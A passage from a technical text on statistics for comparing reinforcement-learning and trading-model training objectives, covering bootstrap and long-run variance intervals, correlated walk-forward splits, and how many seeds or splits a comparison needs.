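The *t* interval includes zero, so the invented result would be "not significant" in a significance test. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) argue against such labels. A test reduces the evidence to yes or no, and readers often take "no" to mean that the methods are equal. With enough data, even a trivial difference can be significant. Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting the effect size and an interval.

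Their evidence comes from a benchmark of 26 Atari games on which most published results used three or five runs per game. They ran five algorithms 100 times on every game, then drew small sets of runs to see what a typical paper might have reported. Median scores varied so much between these sets that some published rankings were doubtful. In one comparison, 5 to 15 runs did not show a significant improvement of one algorithm over another, but a larger number did, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the smaller sets that there was no improvement.

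The same reasoning applies to the five splits. An interval from −0.28 to 6.28 is consistent both with an advantage large enough to matter and with no advantage. Reporting only "not significant" hides the first possibility.

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend a robust average, the interquartile mean. It discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, so a few extreme results cannot dominate. On the Atari games it gave much narrower intervals than the median. They compute the intervals with a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs separately within each game. Three runs on each of 26 games give 78 scores, and the pooled result is far more stable than that for any one game. The intervals were still too narrow with three runs per game, but were good with ten. They estimate that a bootstrap for the mean on a single game needs at least 20 to 30 runs.

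These tools do little for one run on each of five splits. The stratified bootstrap resamples runs within each split, so with one run per arm it always draws the same runs. Every resample then has an average of 3.0, and the interval has no width. For benchmarks with only one or two runs per task, Agarwal and colleagues suggest resampling the tasks as well, to show how the result might change with a different set of tasks. The equivalent here is to resample the splits, which is the percentile bootstrap that gave 0.8 to 4.8. A benchmark of 55 games gives that approach many tasks to sample from, but with five splits it has the faults already described.

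The interquartile mean of the five differences drops the −1 and the +6 and averages 2, 4 and 4 to give 3.3. This discards the only split that A lost and leaves three numbers for judging the uncertainty. In the example with a collapse on split 5, it drops the −36 and the +6 and gives A an advantage of 1.7, although the ordinary average is −5.0.

Whether that is an improvement depends on what the researcher wants to know. Someone who can detect a collapsed run and train again may care mainly about typical runs, but someone who has to use whatever a single run produces needs the failures included in the average. Patterson and colleagues object to trimming for this reason. They saw rare disastrous DQN runs in nearly every environment they tested, and they argue that removing those runs ignores a shortcoming of the algorithm. They consider the interquartile mean most useful across a large collection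 of tasks, some trivial and some nearly impossible, which is the use it was proposed for.

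## Allowing for dependence over time and shared training data

The interval from −0.28 to 6.28 for the invented data rests on the assumption that the five splits are independent. Results from a single historical record are often related instead, and the remedy depends on where the relation comes from:

| Source of the dependence | Remedy | Limit of the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring days or windows within a test period | Long-run variance or block bootstrap | Covers only the models and the period tested |
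| Test periods that overlap or adjoin | Separate the periods, or count related ones as one unit | Leaves few units, and market conditions can outlast any gap |
| Training sets that share data | A wider interval based on an assumed correlation, or separate training sets | The splits don't reveal the correlation, and separate training sets need a far longer history |

### Four times the windows, less than twice the evidence

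Programs that recognise activities such as sitting or climbing stairs from motion sensors usually cut a recording into short windows and classify each one. If every window starts a quarter of a window after the last, so that neighbours overlap by 75%, the same recording gives about four times as many predictions as it would without overlap. Shi, Zhang and Shi (2026), in *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests*, measured what this does to statistical tests. They simulated pairs of classifiers with the same true accuracy, 80%, so that every significant difference was a false positive. A test at the 5% level should produce about 5% of them:

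| Overlap | False positives, windows treated as independent | False positives with a long-run variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| 75% | 16.9% | 7.2% |

On real recordings, 75% overlap gave almost four times as many windows but increased the precision of the comparison (one divided by the variance) by a factor of only 1.75 to 1.94. The extra windows therefore add some information, so dividing the total number of windows by four would overcorrect.

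False positives were far more common when the claim concerned new people. Treating windows as independent gave a false-positive rate of 72.4%, and using the long-run variance lowered it only to 66.2%. In this simulation, each classifier suited some people better than others, and all of one person's windows shared that advantage. A test using one average difference per person had a false-positive rate of 5.5%, but its power to detect a true difference of two percentage points was only 14.1%.

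In one of the real data sets, with 22 people, two classifiers differed in accuracy by 0.07 points. The 95% interval for that difference ran from −0.36 to 0.50 for a claim about the recorded data and from −4.55 to 4.69 for a claim about new people, more than ten times as wide.

The same problem arises if a researcher scores a trading agent on its 20-day return and starts a new window every day, because neighbouring windows share 19 of their 20 days. The test period then corresponds to the person. Correcting for dependence between days improves a claim about one test year, but that year is still only one observation for a claim about other years.

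### Long-run variance, step by step

Suppose a researcher has two trained models and the difference between their returns on each of *T* test days. If the days were independent, the variance of the average difference would be the daily variance divided by *T*. When a high value tends to follow another high value, highs and lows cancel less often and the average varies more. The long-run variance includes this effect. Economists call it HAC, for "heteroskedasticity and autocorrelation consistent", because it allows for both unequal noise and correlation over time. A common version, by Newey and West, works as follows:

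1. Subtract the overall average from each day's difference to get that day's deviation.
2. Average the squared deviations. This is the ordinary variance, γ₀.
3. Multiply each deviation by the one a day later, add up the products and divide by *T*. This is the autocovariance at lag 1, γ₁. Do the same for two days apart, three days apart and so on, up to a chosen maximum lag *L*.
4. Multiply the autocovariance at lag ℓ by the weight 1 − ℓ/(*L* + 1), so that distant days count less.
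5. Add γ₀ and twice the sum of the weighted autocovariances. The factor of two is there because squaring a sum produces each pair of days twice.
6. Divide by *T* and take the square root. This is the standard error of the average.

Suppose 250 days have γ₀ = 1, γ₁ = 0.3, γ₂ = 0.1 and zero autocovariance at longer lags. With *L* = 2, the weights on γ₁ and γ₂ are 2/3 and 1/3, so the long-run variance is 1 + 2 × (0.2 + 0.033), or 1.47. The standard error of the mean is 0.077, compared with 0.063 if the days were independent.

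The true long-run variance in this example is 1 + 2 × 0.4, or 1.8, so *L* = 2 gives too low a figure. Raising *L* to 20 gives 1.75. With real data, however, every added autocovariance is a noisy estimate, so a larger *L* also adds noise. *Emissions-Robust Portfolios* (2026) uses 20 lags, about one trading month, to compare the daily returns of pairs of strategies. Its printed formula leaves out the division by *T* in step 6, which anyone copying it has to restore. Overlap between windows sets a minimum for *L*. At 75% overlap, a window shares data with the next three, and Shi and colleagues use at least twice that many lags.

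Even with a sensible *L*, the method tends to give too many false positives in small samples. Ledoit and Wolf (2008), in *Robust performance hypothesis testing with the Sharpe ratio*, simulated pairs of investment strategies with equal true Sharpe ratios over 120 months. Tests at the 5% level found a difference in 5.3% to 7.9% of cases, depending on the kind of returns.

### Resampling blocks of days

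An ordinary bootstrap draws days one at a time, which destroys their order and any correlation between neighbours. A block bootstrap draws runs of consecutive days instead. Ledoit and Wolf recommend a version that, for two models and one test year of 252 days, goes like this:

1. Choose a block length, for example 21 days.
2. Join the end of the year to its beginning, so that a block can start on any day.
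3. Draw twelve blocks at random, with repeats allowed, and put them in a row. Use both models' returns for each day drawn, which preserves the correlation between the models.
4. Compute the difference between the two Sharpe ratios in this artificial year. Subtract the difference in the real year, and divide by a standard error computed from the artificial year.
5. Repeat this several thousand times, and find the value that 95% of the results do not exceed in size.
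6. The interval is the real difference plus or minus that value times the real standard error.

The value from step 5 replaces the usual 1.96 and is typically somewhat larger in small samples. In the simulations described above, this method gave false positives in 4.8% to 5.7% of cases.

Blocks must be long enough to preserve the dependence but short enough to leave many to draw from. To choose the length, Ledoit and Wolf fit a statistical model to the returns, use it to generate many artificial histories in which the true difference is known, and pick the block length for which the share of intervals containing that difference is closest to 95%.

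In one of their examples, two hedge funds had monthly Sharpe ratios of 1.46 and 1.01 over ten years. An older test, which assumes independent and normally distributed returns, gave a p-value of 0.010, while the block bootstrap gave 0.294. The second fund's returns had a correlation of 0.44 from one month to the next, so its ten years of data contained much less information than 120 independent monthly returns would.

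A block bootstrap cannot make up for a short record. One year contains only twelve separate blocks of 21 days, and every artificial year contains only days from the real one. *Macro Economists in the Machine* (2026) also resamples blocks of returns for all its strategies together, and treats the resulting p-values as "directional evidence" because its sample is short.

### What a Diebold-Mariano test compares

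The Diebold-Mariano test compares two forecasts. For each date, the researcher squares each forecast's error and subtracts one square from the other. The test statistic is the average of these differences divided by its standard error, which is computed from their long-run variance.

Forecasts made *h* steps ahead overlap. Two successive twelve-month forecasts, for instance, share eleven months of unknown events. The standard version therefore includes the autocovariances up to lag *h* − 1, all at full weight. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) show that in small samples the resulting variance estimate is often negative, which leaves no usable standard error. Declining weights like those in the Newey-West method prevent this.

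*Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026), which compares forecasts of Canadian unemployment and inflation, uses a common correction for small samples. The correction multiplies the statistic for *n* forecasts made *h* steps ahead by √((*n* + 1 − 2*h* + *h*(*h* − 1)/*n*)/*n*) and takes the threshold from the *t* distribution. For 60 forecasts made twelve months ahead, the factor is 0.81. When *h* = 1, the corrected statistic is identical to the paired *t* statistic, so it gives no extra protection against correlated splits. For the five invented differences, it is 2.54, with the same p-value as before, 0.064.

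The review *Forecasting* (2020) notes that the test was not originally intended for comparing models, although researchers widely use it that way. The test takes two finished series of forecasts. If the models from split 4 each make 250 daily forecasts, a small p-value is evidence that objective A's model would keep its lead on more days of the same kind. Training again with a new seed would replace both series, and the standard error does not include this variation, so the test compares the forecasts from two particular runs rather than the objectives used to train them.

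The review lists extensions that allow for errors in estimated parameters, which arise because different training data would have given different estimates. Randomness in training is a separate source of variation.

### One hundred seeds on the same days

The opposite mistake is to treat runs as the sample when the claim is about days. Lin and colleagues trained 100 models and, for each one, averaged the daily correlation between its ranking of stocks and the actual returns. Testing the 100 averages against zero gives p = 0.00018. They call this test invalid because they scored all the models on the same 345 days and the models' results are correlated.

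If the p-value came from a two-sided *t*-test, it implies a standard error of about 0.0011. Treating days as the units gives the standard error of 0.0054 calculated earlier, about five times as large and greater than the average correlation of 0.0043. The scores of random rankings on those days varied by about as much, 0.005 to 0.007.

The small p-value supports the narrow claim that this training procedure produces a positive average correlation on those particular days. Luck in the period could explain that correlation. If training tends to favour volatile stocks, for example, and volatile stocks happened to do well, most of the 100 models would benefit at once. Another thousand seeds would make the p-value smaller without making skill on other days any more likely.

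### The noise in one year's Sharpe ratio

We can learn little about a trading model from one test year. Let σ be the standard deviation of its daily returns. If the days are independent, the average daily return over 252 days has a standard error of σ/√252. The Sharpe ratio divides the average by σ, which reduces the standard error to 1/√252, and annualising multiplies it by √252. The standard error of the annual ratio is therefore about 1, whatever the strategy.

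Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, derived more complete formulas. For independent, normally distributed returns, the standard error of a daily ratio *S* is √((1 + *S*²/2)/*T*), where the *S*²/2 term reflects uncertainty about σ. At an annual ratio of 1, this term increases the standard error by about 0.1%. By this formula, a model that scores 1.0 in one test year has a 95% interval from roughly −1 to 3, and halving the standard error takes four years of data.

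Twenty years would reduce it to about 0.22, still large compared with the usual gaps between strategies. *Simple Dynamic Stock/Bond/Gold Portfolios* (2026) compares six portfolios over twenty years and describes its intervals as wide. The portfolio with the highest overall Sharpe ratio ranked first in only two of the four five-year periods.

Lo also warns against routinely multiplying a monthly ratio by √12 to annualize it. Ledoit and Wolf describe a correlation of about 0.2 between successive months' returns as typical for hedge funds. At that correlation, yearly returns vary more than they would if monthly returns were uncorrelated, so multiplying by √12 overstates the annual ratio by about 20%.

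The difference between two strategies' ratios can be estimated much more precisely than either ratio, because shared market movements cancel. If the daily returns of the two strategies have correlation *r* and both ratios are modest, the standard error of the difference over one year is about √(2(1 − *r*)). This is 1.4 for uncorrelated strategies, 1.0 at a correlation of 0.5, 0.45 at 0.9 and 0.2 at 0.98. Noise from the test days therefore interferes less with comparing two objectives when they lead to nearly the same portfolio. The researcher should measure *r* from the returns instead of assuming it is high, since two portfolios can share most of their stocks and still have very different results.

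### Five splits with a correlation of 0.2

The methods for neighbouring days do not help when the five splits themselves are related. Suppose that each paired difference has variance *V* and any two have correlation ρ. By the formula given earlier for correlated results, the variance of the average of *K* differences is

*V*(1 + (*K* − 1)ρ)/*K*

For five splits and a correlation of 0.2, this is 0.36*V*, compared with 0.20*V* for independent splits.

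The correlation also distorts the estimate of *V*. Whatever the differences have in common moves all five up or down together, so it doesn't contribute to the spread between them. On average the sample variance equals *V*(1 − ρ), or 0.8*V* here. The usual calculation divides this by five and gets 0.16*V*, when the true variance of the average is 0.36*V*. The true variance is 0.36/0.16, or 2.25 times, as large, so the interval should be √2.25, or 1.5 times, as wide. In general the factor is

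√((1 + (*K* − 1)ρ)/(1 − ρ))

In the invented example, the margin grows from 3.28 to 4.9 and the interval becomes −1.9 to 7.9. Other correlations give these results:

| Assumed correlation | Factor | Corrected interval | Actual coverage of the uncorrected 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.3 to 6.3 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 1.25 | −1.1 to 7.1 | 91% |
| 0.2 | 1.50 | −1.9 to 7.9 | 86% |
| 0.4 | 2.08 | −3.8 to 9.8 | 75% |

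The last column assumes normally distributed differences. A negative correlation would make the correct interval narrower, but shared data and persistent market conditions usually raise the correlation.

ρ cannot be estimated from the five differences. Their deviations from the mean are +1, −1, −4, +3 and +1. The products of the ten pairs of deviations average −1.4, and dividing by the average squared deviation, 5.6, gives a correlation of −0.25. Any other five numbers would also give −0.25, because deviations from a mean always add up to zero. The same five differences could result from an overall advantage of 3, or from an advantage of 1 plus shared luck that adds 2 to every difference.

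Looking only at neighbouring splits is hardly better. The four neighbouring pairs give a correlation of −0.21, with a standard error of roughly 0.45.

Running more seeds per split reduces the independent training noise in each difference but not the variation shared between splits. The shared variation then makes up more of the remaining variance, so the correlation between the splits rises. The interval narrows, but it needs a larger correction for that correlation.

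### Test periods that overlap or adjoin

Suppose a researcher tests on twelve months at a time and moves the test period forward by three months. Five such tests cover only 24 months, and pairs of tests share half their months on average. If the results depended only on the test months, and those were independent, the average correlation between splits would be 0.5. The formula gives a factor of about 2.4. New training runs for each split add independent noise and lower the correlation, but the simplest remedy is to use test periods that don't overlap.

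Adjacent test periods can still be related, because a boom or a crisis can continue from one into the next. A gap between test periods helps if market conditions change during the gap, but some conditions last for years, and the gap uses up historical data.

When there are many separate series, a researcher can treat each whole series as one unit of analysis. Opoku and Banahene (2026) did this in *Spectral Similarity Weights for Adaptive Conformal Prediction* to compare methods for putting ranges around forecasts. They tested every method on four consecutive stretches of each of nine public series, including US petrol prices, sunspots and German electricity consumption. That gives 36 tests, but the four tests on the same series are not independent.

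They therefore computed two bootstrap intervals, one that resamples the 36 tests as if they were independent and one that resamples the nine series, keeping all of each series' tests together. One method, for example, reduced the average error in coverage (how often outcomes fall inside the stated ranges) by 0.062. The interval for this reduction was 0.029 to 0.100 when they resampled tests. When they resampled series, it was 0.016 to 0.121, almost 1.5 times as wide.

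They also ran a sign-flip test on the nine series averages. The smallest p-value this test can give is 2/512, or about 0.004. They still call their intervals indicative, because there are only nine series.

Their study also shows that a block bootstrap on a single series can find a clear difference between methods that is not clear across several series. On monthly US utility output, the ranges from the new method contained 10.1 percentage points fewer outcomes than those from a standard method (95% interval for the difference −15.9 to −3.4, from a bootstrap with 20-month blocks). Yet across all nine series, the two methods' coverage errors did not clearly differ (p = 0.43). The utility result was good evidence about one stretch of that series, where the new method relied on too few past observations.

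A comparison on one stock market has only one series to resample. Adding other markets helps less than adding independent ones would, because markets often fall together.

### Training sets that share data

With the expanding window described earlier, all five training sets contain years 1 to 4. With a rolling four-year window, neighbouring training sets share three of their four years, while those of splits 1 and 5 share none. In both designs, year 5 is the test period for split 1 and training data for later splits.

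Lei (2017), in *Cross-Validation with Confidence*, distinguishes uncertainty due to a limited test sample from uncertainty due to a limited training sample, which may be unrepresentative. Splits that share training data also share the second kind of uncertainty. If a crash in year 2 makes models trained with objective A unusually cautious, that caution may help or hurt A in every test whose training set includes that year.

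A gap between training and test data, one of the designs that Cerqueira and colleagues compare, makes a test more independent of its own training set but does not stop different splits from sharing training data. Avoiding all overlap between five splits, each with four years of training and one year of testing, would need 25 years of history instead of nine.

#### What theory proves for cross-validation

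Ordinary cross-validation has a similar problem. It divides a data set into *k* parts and tests on each in turn after training on all the others, so the training sets overlap heavily. Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020) proved in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* that the interval formed by the average error plus or minus 1.96σ/√*n* still has coverage that approaches 95% as *n* grows. Here σ is estimated from the data, and *n* is the number of data points, not parts.

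The proof requires independent data points from the same distribution and a stable learning method, roughly one for which replacing a single training example hardly changes how the model's errors are distributed over the test points. Other methods guarantee coverage even for a limited number of data points, but they need stronger stability assumptions and known limits on the errors or the data, and their intervals are usually too wide to be informative. In one experiment by Bayle and colleagues, the narrowest such interval was 91 times as wide as their own widest interval.

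Chronological comparisons in reinforcement learning do not meet these conditions. Trading days are not independent, their distribution changes over time, and walk-forward testing never tests on the earliest years. Stability is also doubtful, because rounding differences alone may have led the trading agents of Lin and colleagues towards very different portfolios.

The interval also has a different target, the average error of the *k* models actually trained, with the randomness of training held fixed. It therefore leaves out the seed noise that matters for a claim comparing two objectives. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) reviews theorems for this target and for a broader one, the expected error of the training method, which is closer to a claim about objectives.

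*Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error* (Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) tests 13 interval methods on 19 prediction problems. It covers only independent data and leaves out a method designed for time series, so its recommendations don't settle which interval to use for chronological splits.

#### The Nadeau-Bengio correction

One source for their 13 methods is a 2003 paper by Nadeau and Bengio, whose well-known correction applies when a researcher repeatedly divides one data set at random into training and test parts. The usual variance of the average is the sample variance times 1/*K*. The correction replaces 1/*K* with

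1/*K* + (size of test set)/(size of training set)

With five splits, each with four years of training and one year of testing, this is 1/5 + 1/4, or 0.45, instead of 0.20. The variance is therefore 2.25 times as large and the interval 1.5 times as wide. A correlation of 0.2 gives the same figures, because the correction is the earlier formula with ρ set to the test set's share of the data, here one year in five.

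That choice of ρ makes sense for random splits. Two random test sets, each with a fifth of the data, share on average a fifth of their items, so their results are correlated even if the training data make no difference. Walk-forward test periods share no days, so the same reasoning would give a correlation of zero. Their correlation comes from shared training years and lasting market conditions, and the ratio of test to training data measures neither. Even for random splits the correction is an approximation, and Bayle and colleagues list a *t*-test from the same 2003 paper among popular tests without a proven guarantee.

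A correlation of 0.2 is therefore a convention for chronological splits. A researcher who adopts it before seeing the results can report the interval from −1.9 to 7.9 beside the ordinary one. Readers who suspect stronger dependence can apply a larger factor.

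## How many seeds and how many splits

With one run per arm on each of five splits, the 95% confidence interval for objective A's advantage runs from −0.28 to 6.28, and any dependence between the splits makes it wider. A researcher who needs a clearer answer can train more seeds on the same splits or add splits, and which works better depends on the claim they want to make.

### From a target gap to a sample size

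Planning starts from the smallest true gap that would matter in practice, Δ. The usual targets are a 5% significance level and 80% power.

Take the paired differences first. If one difference has variance *V* and the *K* splits are independent, the average has a standard error of √(*V*/*K*). A two-sided test finds a difference when the average lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. When the true gap is Δ, the averages from repeated studies scatter around Δ, and 80% of them lie above the point 0.84 standard errors below it. For 80% power, that point must coincide with the threshold, so Δ has to equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving Δ = 2.80 × √(*V*/*K*) for *K* gives

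*K* = 7.85 × *V* / Δ²

For two independent arms with *n* runs each on the same split and a seed variance of σ², the difference between the averages has variance 2σ²/*n*. The same steps give

*n* = 15.7 × σ² / Δ² runs per arm

In both formulas, halving the gap quadruples the number of runs.

In the invented data, *V* is 7. To detect a true advantage of 3 points, the first formula gives 7.85 × 7/9 = 6.1, which rounds up to seven splits. This is too few, because the multiplier 1.96 is correct only when the standard deviation is known. With seven splits the correct multiplier is 2.45, and the power is about 70%, compared with 85% under the normal approximation. Nine splits give 84%. Adding two splits to the result of the first formula, or one run per arm to the result of the second, is a good correction. The error matters most when the result is small.

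With the original five splits, the power is only 49%, so if A's true advantage were 3 points, about half of such experiments would fail to detect it.

Simulations support the two-arm formula. In their 2019 guide, Colas and colleagues repeatedly drew two sets of scores with a known gap and counted how often a *t*-test detected it. For a gap of one standard deviation, power was 56% with ten runs per arm and 87% with 20, and the corrected formula gives 17 runs for 80%. The shape of the scores hardly mattered at 20 runs, with power of 87% for scores with two peaks and 88% for strongly skewed ones. For a gap of half a standard deviation, the formula gives 64 runs per arm. Colas and colleagues recommend about 100, but they tested no number between 50 runs, which had 69% power, and 100, which had 94%.

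### Gains of 5, 3 and 2 points

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) applies the two-arm formula to language models trained with rewards a program can check, such as whether an answer is correct. The standard deviation between runs was about 5 percentage points.

| True gain | Formula | Verma's count per arm | With the correction for small samples |
|---|---|---|---|
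| 5 points | 15.7 | 16 | 17 |
| 3 points | 43.6 | 44 | 45 |
| 2 points | 98.1 | about 99 | 100 |

The published counts are correct to within one run, but they apply only if the standard deviation between runs is 5 points. Verma warns against substituting another measure of spread, such as the variation between checkpoints of one run or the sampling error of the test set.

One caption in the book describes a five-point gain as defensible with three seeds, but the table itself correctly gives 16 seeds. In simulations by Colas and colleagues, three runs per arm detected a gap of one standard deviation only about 16% of the time.

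Verma also points out that reducing the noise can be more efficient than adding seeds. Models with weights compressed to four bits had about a third of the standard deviation across seeds of models with 16-bit weights. The variance was therefore about a ninth as large, which cut the number of seeds needed for one comparison from 56 to about seven.

A ratio like this takes many runs to establish. With five runs of each kind, even a ninefold difference in measured variance would be compatible with equal true variances. Compression may also change which objective wins, so a result from compressed models may not hold for uncompressed ones. Verma had to retract an earlier claim, based on one seed, that compression did not reduce quality.

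### When one seed is enough

Verma argues that one seed is sometimes enough and gives an example from EAGLE-3, a method for speeding up language models. A small draft model proposes several tokens (pieces of words) at once, and the main model accepts or rejects them. The average number of tokens accepted had a standard deviation of 0.082 between prompts, and the result varied by only 1.6 percentage points across temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. Verma concludes that the single-seed estimate is accurate to within about 2 points.

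The argument works here because both models are already trained. A new seed would change only the words they produce, and averaging over many prompts removes most of that variation. The claim is about these particular models, so test items are the right unit of analysis.

However, Verma states the principle more broadly, saying that one seed is enough if the variation within a single trial shows that the variation between seeds must be small. Variation within a single training run can't show that. In *Why2Speak*, runs with the accuracy reward differed far more than the choice of test items could explain, and nothing inside any one of those runs would have revealed this. Verma's list of exceptions avoids this mistake by ruling out single-seed claims about small accuracy gains from reinforcement learning and about whether a method is stable from run to run.

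One training run per arm can be enough when the gap is very large and earlier experiments have measured the noise. With *n* set to 1, the two-arm formula requires a gap of about four seed standard deviations (√15.7). With Verma's 5 points of noise, the gain would have to be about 20 points. The gap between the two rewards in *MLToolBench* was far larger than four standard deviations, but the experimenters could know this only because they had repeated the runs.

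### What a five-run pilot leaves uncertain

*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) strongly influenced how reinforcement-learning researchers calculate seed counts. Its opening example compares two groups of runs on a simulated running robot, with five seeds in each group. Both groups use the same algorithm, DDPG, with the same training settings, yet Welch's test finds a significant difference between them (p = 0.031).

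Their method is to run a pilot, use its standard deviations to choose the number of seeds, then run the full comparison and test it. In their example, they compared two versions of DDPG that explore in different ways. Five pilot runs of each gave averages of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. They calculated that five runs of each had a 49% chance of detecting a true gap of that size and that ten had an 81% chance. With ten runs of each, the p-value was 0.0037.

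Ten runs is too low a target for general use, for two reasons. The calculation is for a one-sided test, which looks for an advantage in only one direction, and a two-sided test would need about 13 runs per arm. The calculation also treats the gap observed in the pilot as the true gap, but researchers are more likely to follow up a pilot with a large gap, and such gaps are often partly luck. It is safer to plan for the smallest gap that would matter.

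Colas and colleagues show that a five-run pilot can also easily underestimate the standard deviation by 40%. In one of their examples, that error reduces the calculated requirement from 17 seeds to seven. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs and a final sample larger than the calculation suggests.

With five values, as in the earlier pilot, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The required sample size depends on the square of the standard deviation, so it can be wrong by a much larger factor. The five invented differences have an estimated standard deviation of 2.65, and detecting a three-point advantage could take anywhere from five splits to more than 50. Even with 20 values, the upper end of the range for the calculated sample size is almost four times the lower end.

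Few researchers have the resources for a 20-run pilot. With five runs, they can guard against underestimating the standard deviation by multiplying their estimate by 1.56. The true standard deviation exceeds the adjusted figure only about one time in five. The adjustment makes the planned sample about 2.4 times as large.

### Three runs that happen to agree

*CRAX* shows how intervals narrow with more seeds. Its fast simulator made it practical to train eight algorithms with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. On average, the half-width of the 95% interval for a final score was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five.

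The interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 on two of the tasks (reaching a target with a robot arm and pushing a block). The first three runs happened to give similar results, and the other 17 showed that the true spread was larger.

The paper describes the gains beyond five seeds as small and uses ten for its main results. The large improvement from three seeds to five makes five seem more sufficient than it is. Over that range, the *t* multiplier falls from 4.30 to 2.78 and the standard error falls by 23%, which together halve the width of a *t* interval. If the spread stays the same, going from five seeds to 20 still shrinks the interval by more than 60%.

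These intervals also describe the score of a single algorithm, not the difference between two. If two algorithms have similar means and each mean has an interval with a half-width of 22%, the interval for their difference has a half-width of about 26%. A comparison with five seeds would therefore often miss a 10% improvement.

The number of seeds needed varies by task. With ten seeds, the half-width of the confidence interval was about 5% on two of the navigation tasks but stayed near 30% on three other tasks, including block pushing, partly because some runs never learned a useful policy.

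### Spending runs on seeds or on splits

Let *N* = *K* × *n* be the total number of runs per arm, with *n* on each of *K* splits. For a claim about similar periods, the earlier formula for the variance of the average advantage then becomes

split-by-objective variance / *K* + 2 × seed variance / *N*

If the budget fixes *N*, the second term stays the same however the researcher divides the runs, but the first term shrinks as *K* grows. The best design is therefore one run per arm on as many independent splits as possible. This design is an efficient way to study periods in general, provided there are enough of them.

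The invented example has a split-by-objective variance of 2.5 and a seed variance of 2.25 in each arm:

| Design | Runs per arm | Standard error, similar periods | 95% margin, similar periods | Standard error, tested periods only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 splits, 1 run each | 5 | 1.18 | ±3.3 | 0.95 |
| 5 splits, 2 runs each | 10 | 0.97 | ±2.7 | 0.67 |
| 10 splits, 1 run each | 10 | 0.84 | ±1.9 | 0.67 |
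| 5 splits, 5 runs each | 25 | 0.82 | ±2.3 | 0.42 |
| 5 splits, unlimited runs | unlimited | 0.71 | ±2.0 | 0 |

Ten splits with one run each give nearly the same standard error as five splits with five runs each, using 40% of the computing. The margin of error is smaller with ten splits, because ten differences give a better estimate of the spread and so a lower *t* multiplier. It is also slightly smaller than the margin from five splits with unlimited seeds. Adding seeds cannot reduce the standard error on five splits below 0.71, because each of the five periods may happen to favour one objective.

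The table assumes that training luck accounts for 4.5 of the total variance of 7 and periods for the other 2.5, but this division is very uncertain. If training luck caused all of the variation, five runs on each of five splits would lower the standard error from 1.18 to 0.53. If the periods caused all of it, the extra runs would leave the standard error at 1.18. Doubling the number of independent splits to ten, with one run on each, would lower it to 0.84 in either case. A researcher who doesn't know the cause of the variation should therefore add splits when the history is long enough.

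If a claim covers only the periods tested, the first term disappears and the standard error depends only on *N*. Extra seeds are then the obvious choice, because they add precision without changing the periods the claim covers.

### Why cutting history into shorter splits is not free

A researcher with five years of test data could get ten splits by testing on half-years, but these would give less information than ten separate years.

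Suppose that 1.5 of the split-by-objective variance of 2.5 comes from the limited number of test days, and 1.0 comes from market conditions that last for a whole calendar year. Halving the test periods has a different effect on each part of the variance:

- The part from test days doubles to 3.0 per split, because each split has half as many days. Averaged over ten splits it contributes 0.30, exactly as 1.5 did over five.
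- The part from market conditions still contributes 1.0/5, or 0.20, because the two halves of a year share the same conditions.
- Training luck falls from 4.5/5 to 4.5/10, or 0.45, because there are twice as many runs.

The total variance is 0.95, so the standard error is 0.97, the same as for a second seed on each of the original five splits. Ten separate years would give a standard error of 0.84. Cutting the history into half-years reduces the error only by adding training runs, and an analysis that treats the ten half-years as independent will give an interval that is too narrow.

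Shorter splits can also change what the comparison measures. If the researcher retrains before every test period, models tested on half-years are never more than six months out of date. An objective that produces good models for six months may do worse over a year. Halving a one-year test period also makes each score noisier, raising the standard error of an annualised Sharpe ratio from about 1 to about 1.4.

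### A calculation that gave 540 test periods

Deep, Deep and Lamptey (2025), in *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading*, tested a trading system on 34 successive quarters between 2015 and 2024. A simple reinforcement-learning agent learned which of five kinds of trading signal to act on. Each split used 252 trading days for training and the next 63 for testing. The system earned an average of 0.14% per quarter with a standard deviation of 0.82%, so its average was 0.17 standard deviations above zero (p = 0.34).

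They estimate the study's power at about 12% and say that 80% power would take about 540 test periods. They were testing one series of returns against zero, so the formula for paired differences applies, and it gives 7.85/0.17², or about 272 periods. The formula for two separate groups gives 543 per group, which suggests that they used it by mistake. They also list 173 periods for 50% power and 319 for 70%, but neither formula gives those numbers.

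The correction makes little practical difference, because both 272 quarters (68 years) and 540 quarters (135 years) are impractically long. Deep and colleagues suggest adding markets in Europe and Asia to obtain more than 100 test periods. Because markets often move together, these would amount to fewer than 100 independent periods.

This study calculates power from the observed effect, which also adds no information beyond the p-value, since both follow from the same average and standard error. It is more useful to calculate what effect the study could have detected. With 34 periods, it would have 80% power if the true average return were about half a standard deviation, or 0.4% per quarter, almost three times the observed return. Researchers can use the same calculation to compare two objectives by replacing the returns with paired differences.

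### Sharing seeds between the arms

If both arms use the same seeds, some of their luck may cancel when the researcher subtracts one score from the other. For *n* pairs of runs, the variance of the average difference is

(variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B) / *n*

The covariance is positive when seeds that are lucky for A also tend to be lucky for B. If both arms have seed variance σ² and their scores have correlation ρ, the formula becomes 2σ²(1 − ρ)/*n*. A correlation of 0.5 therefore reduces the variance as much as doubling the number of runs. In the invented example, it would cut the variance from training luck from 4.5 to 2.25 and the standard error for five splits from 1.18 to 0.97.

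In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) found large gains from pairing seeds in a simulated economy where a government and 100 households all learn their behaviour. In one arm the government could set taxes and spending, and in the other it could also pay everyone a basic income. Sharma trained both arms with the same 22 seeds under each of three goals for the government: more output, less inequality, or both.

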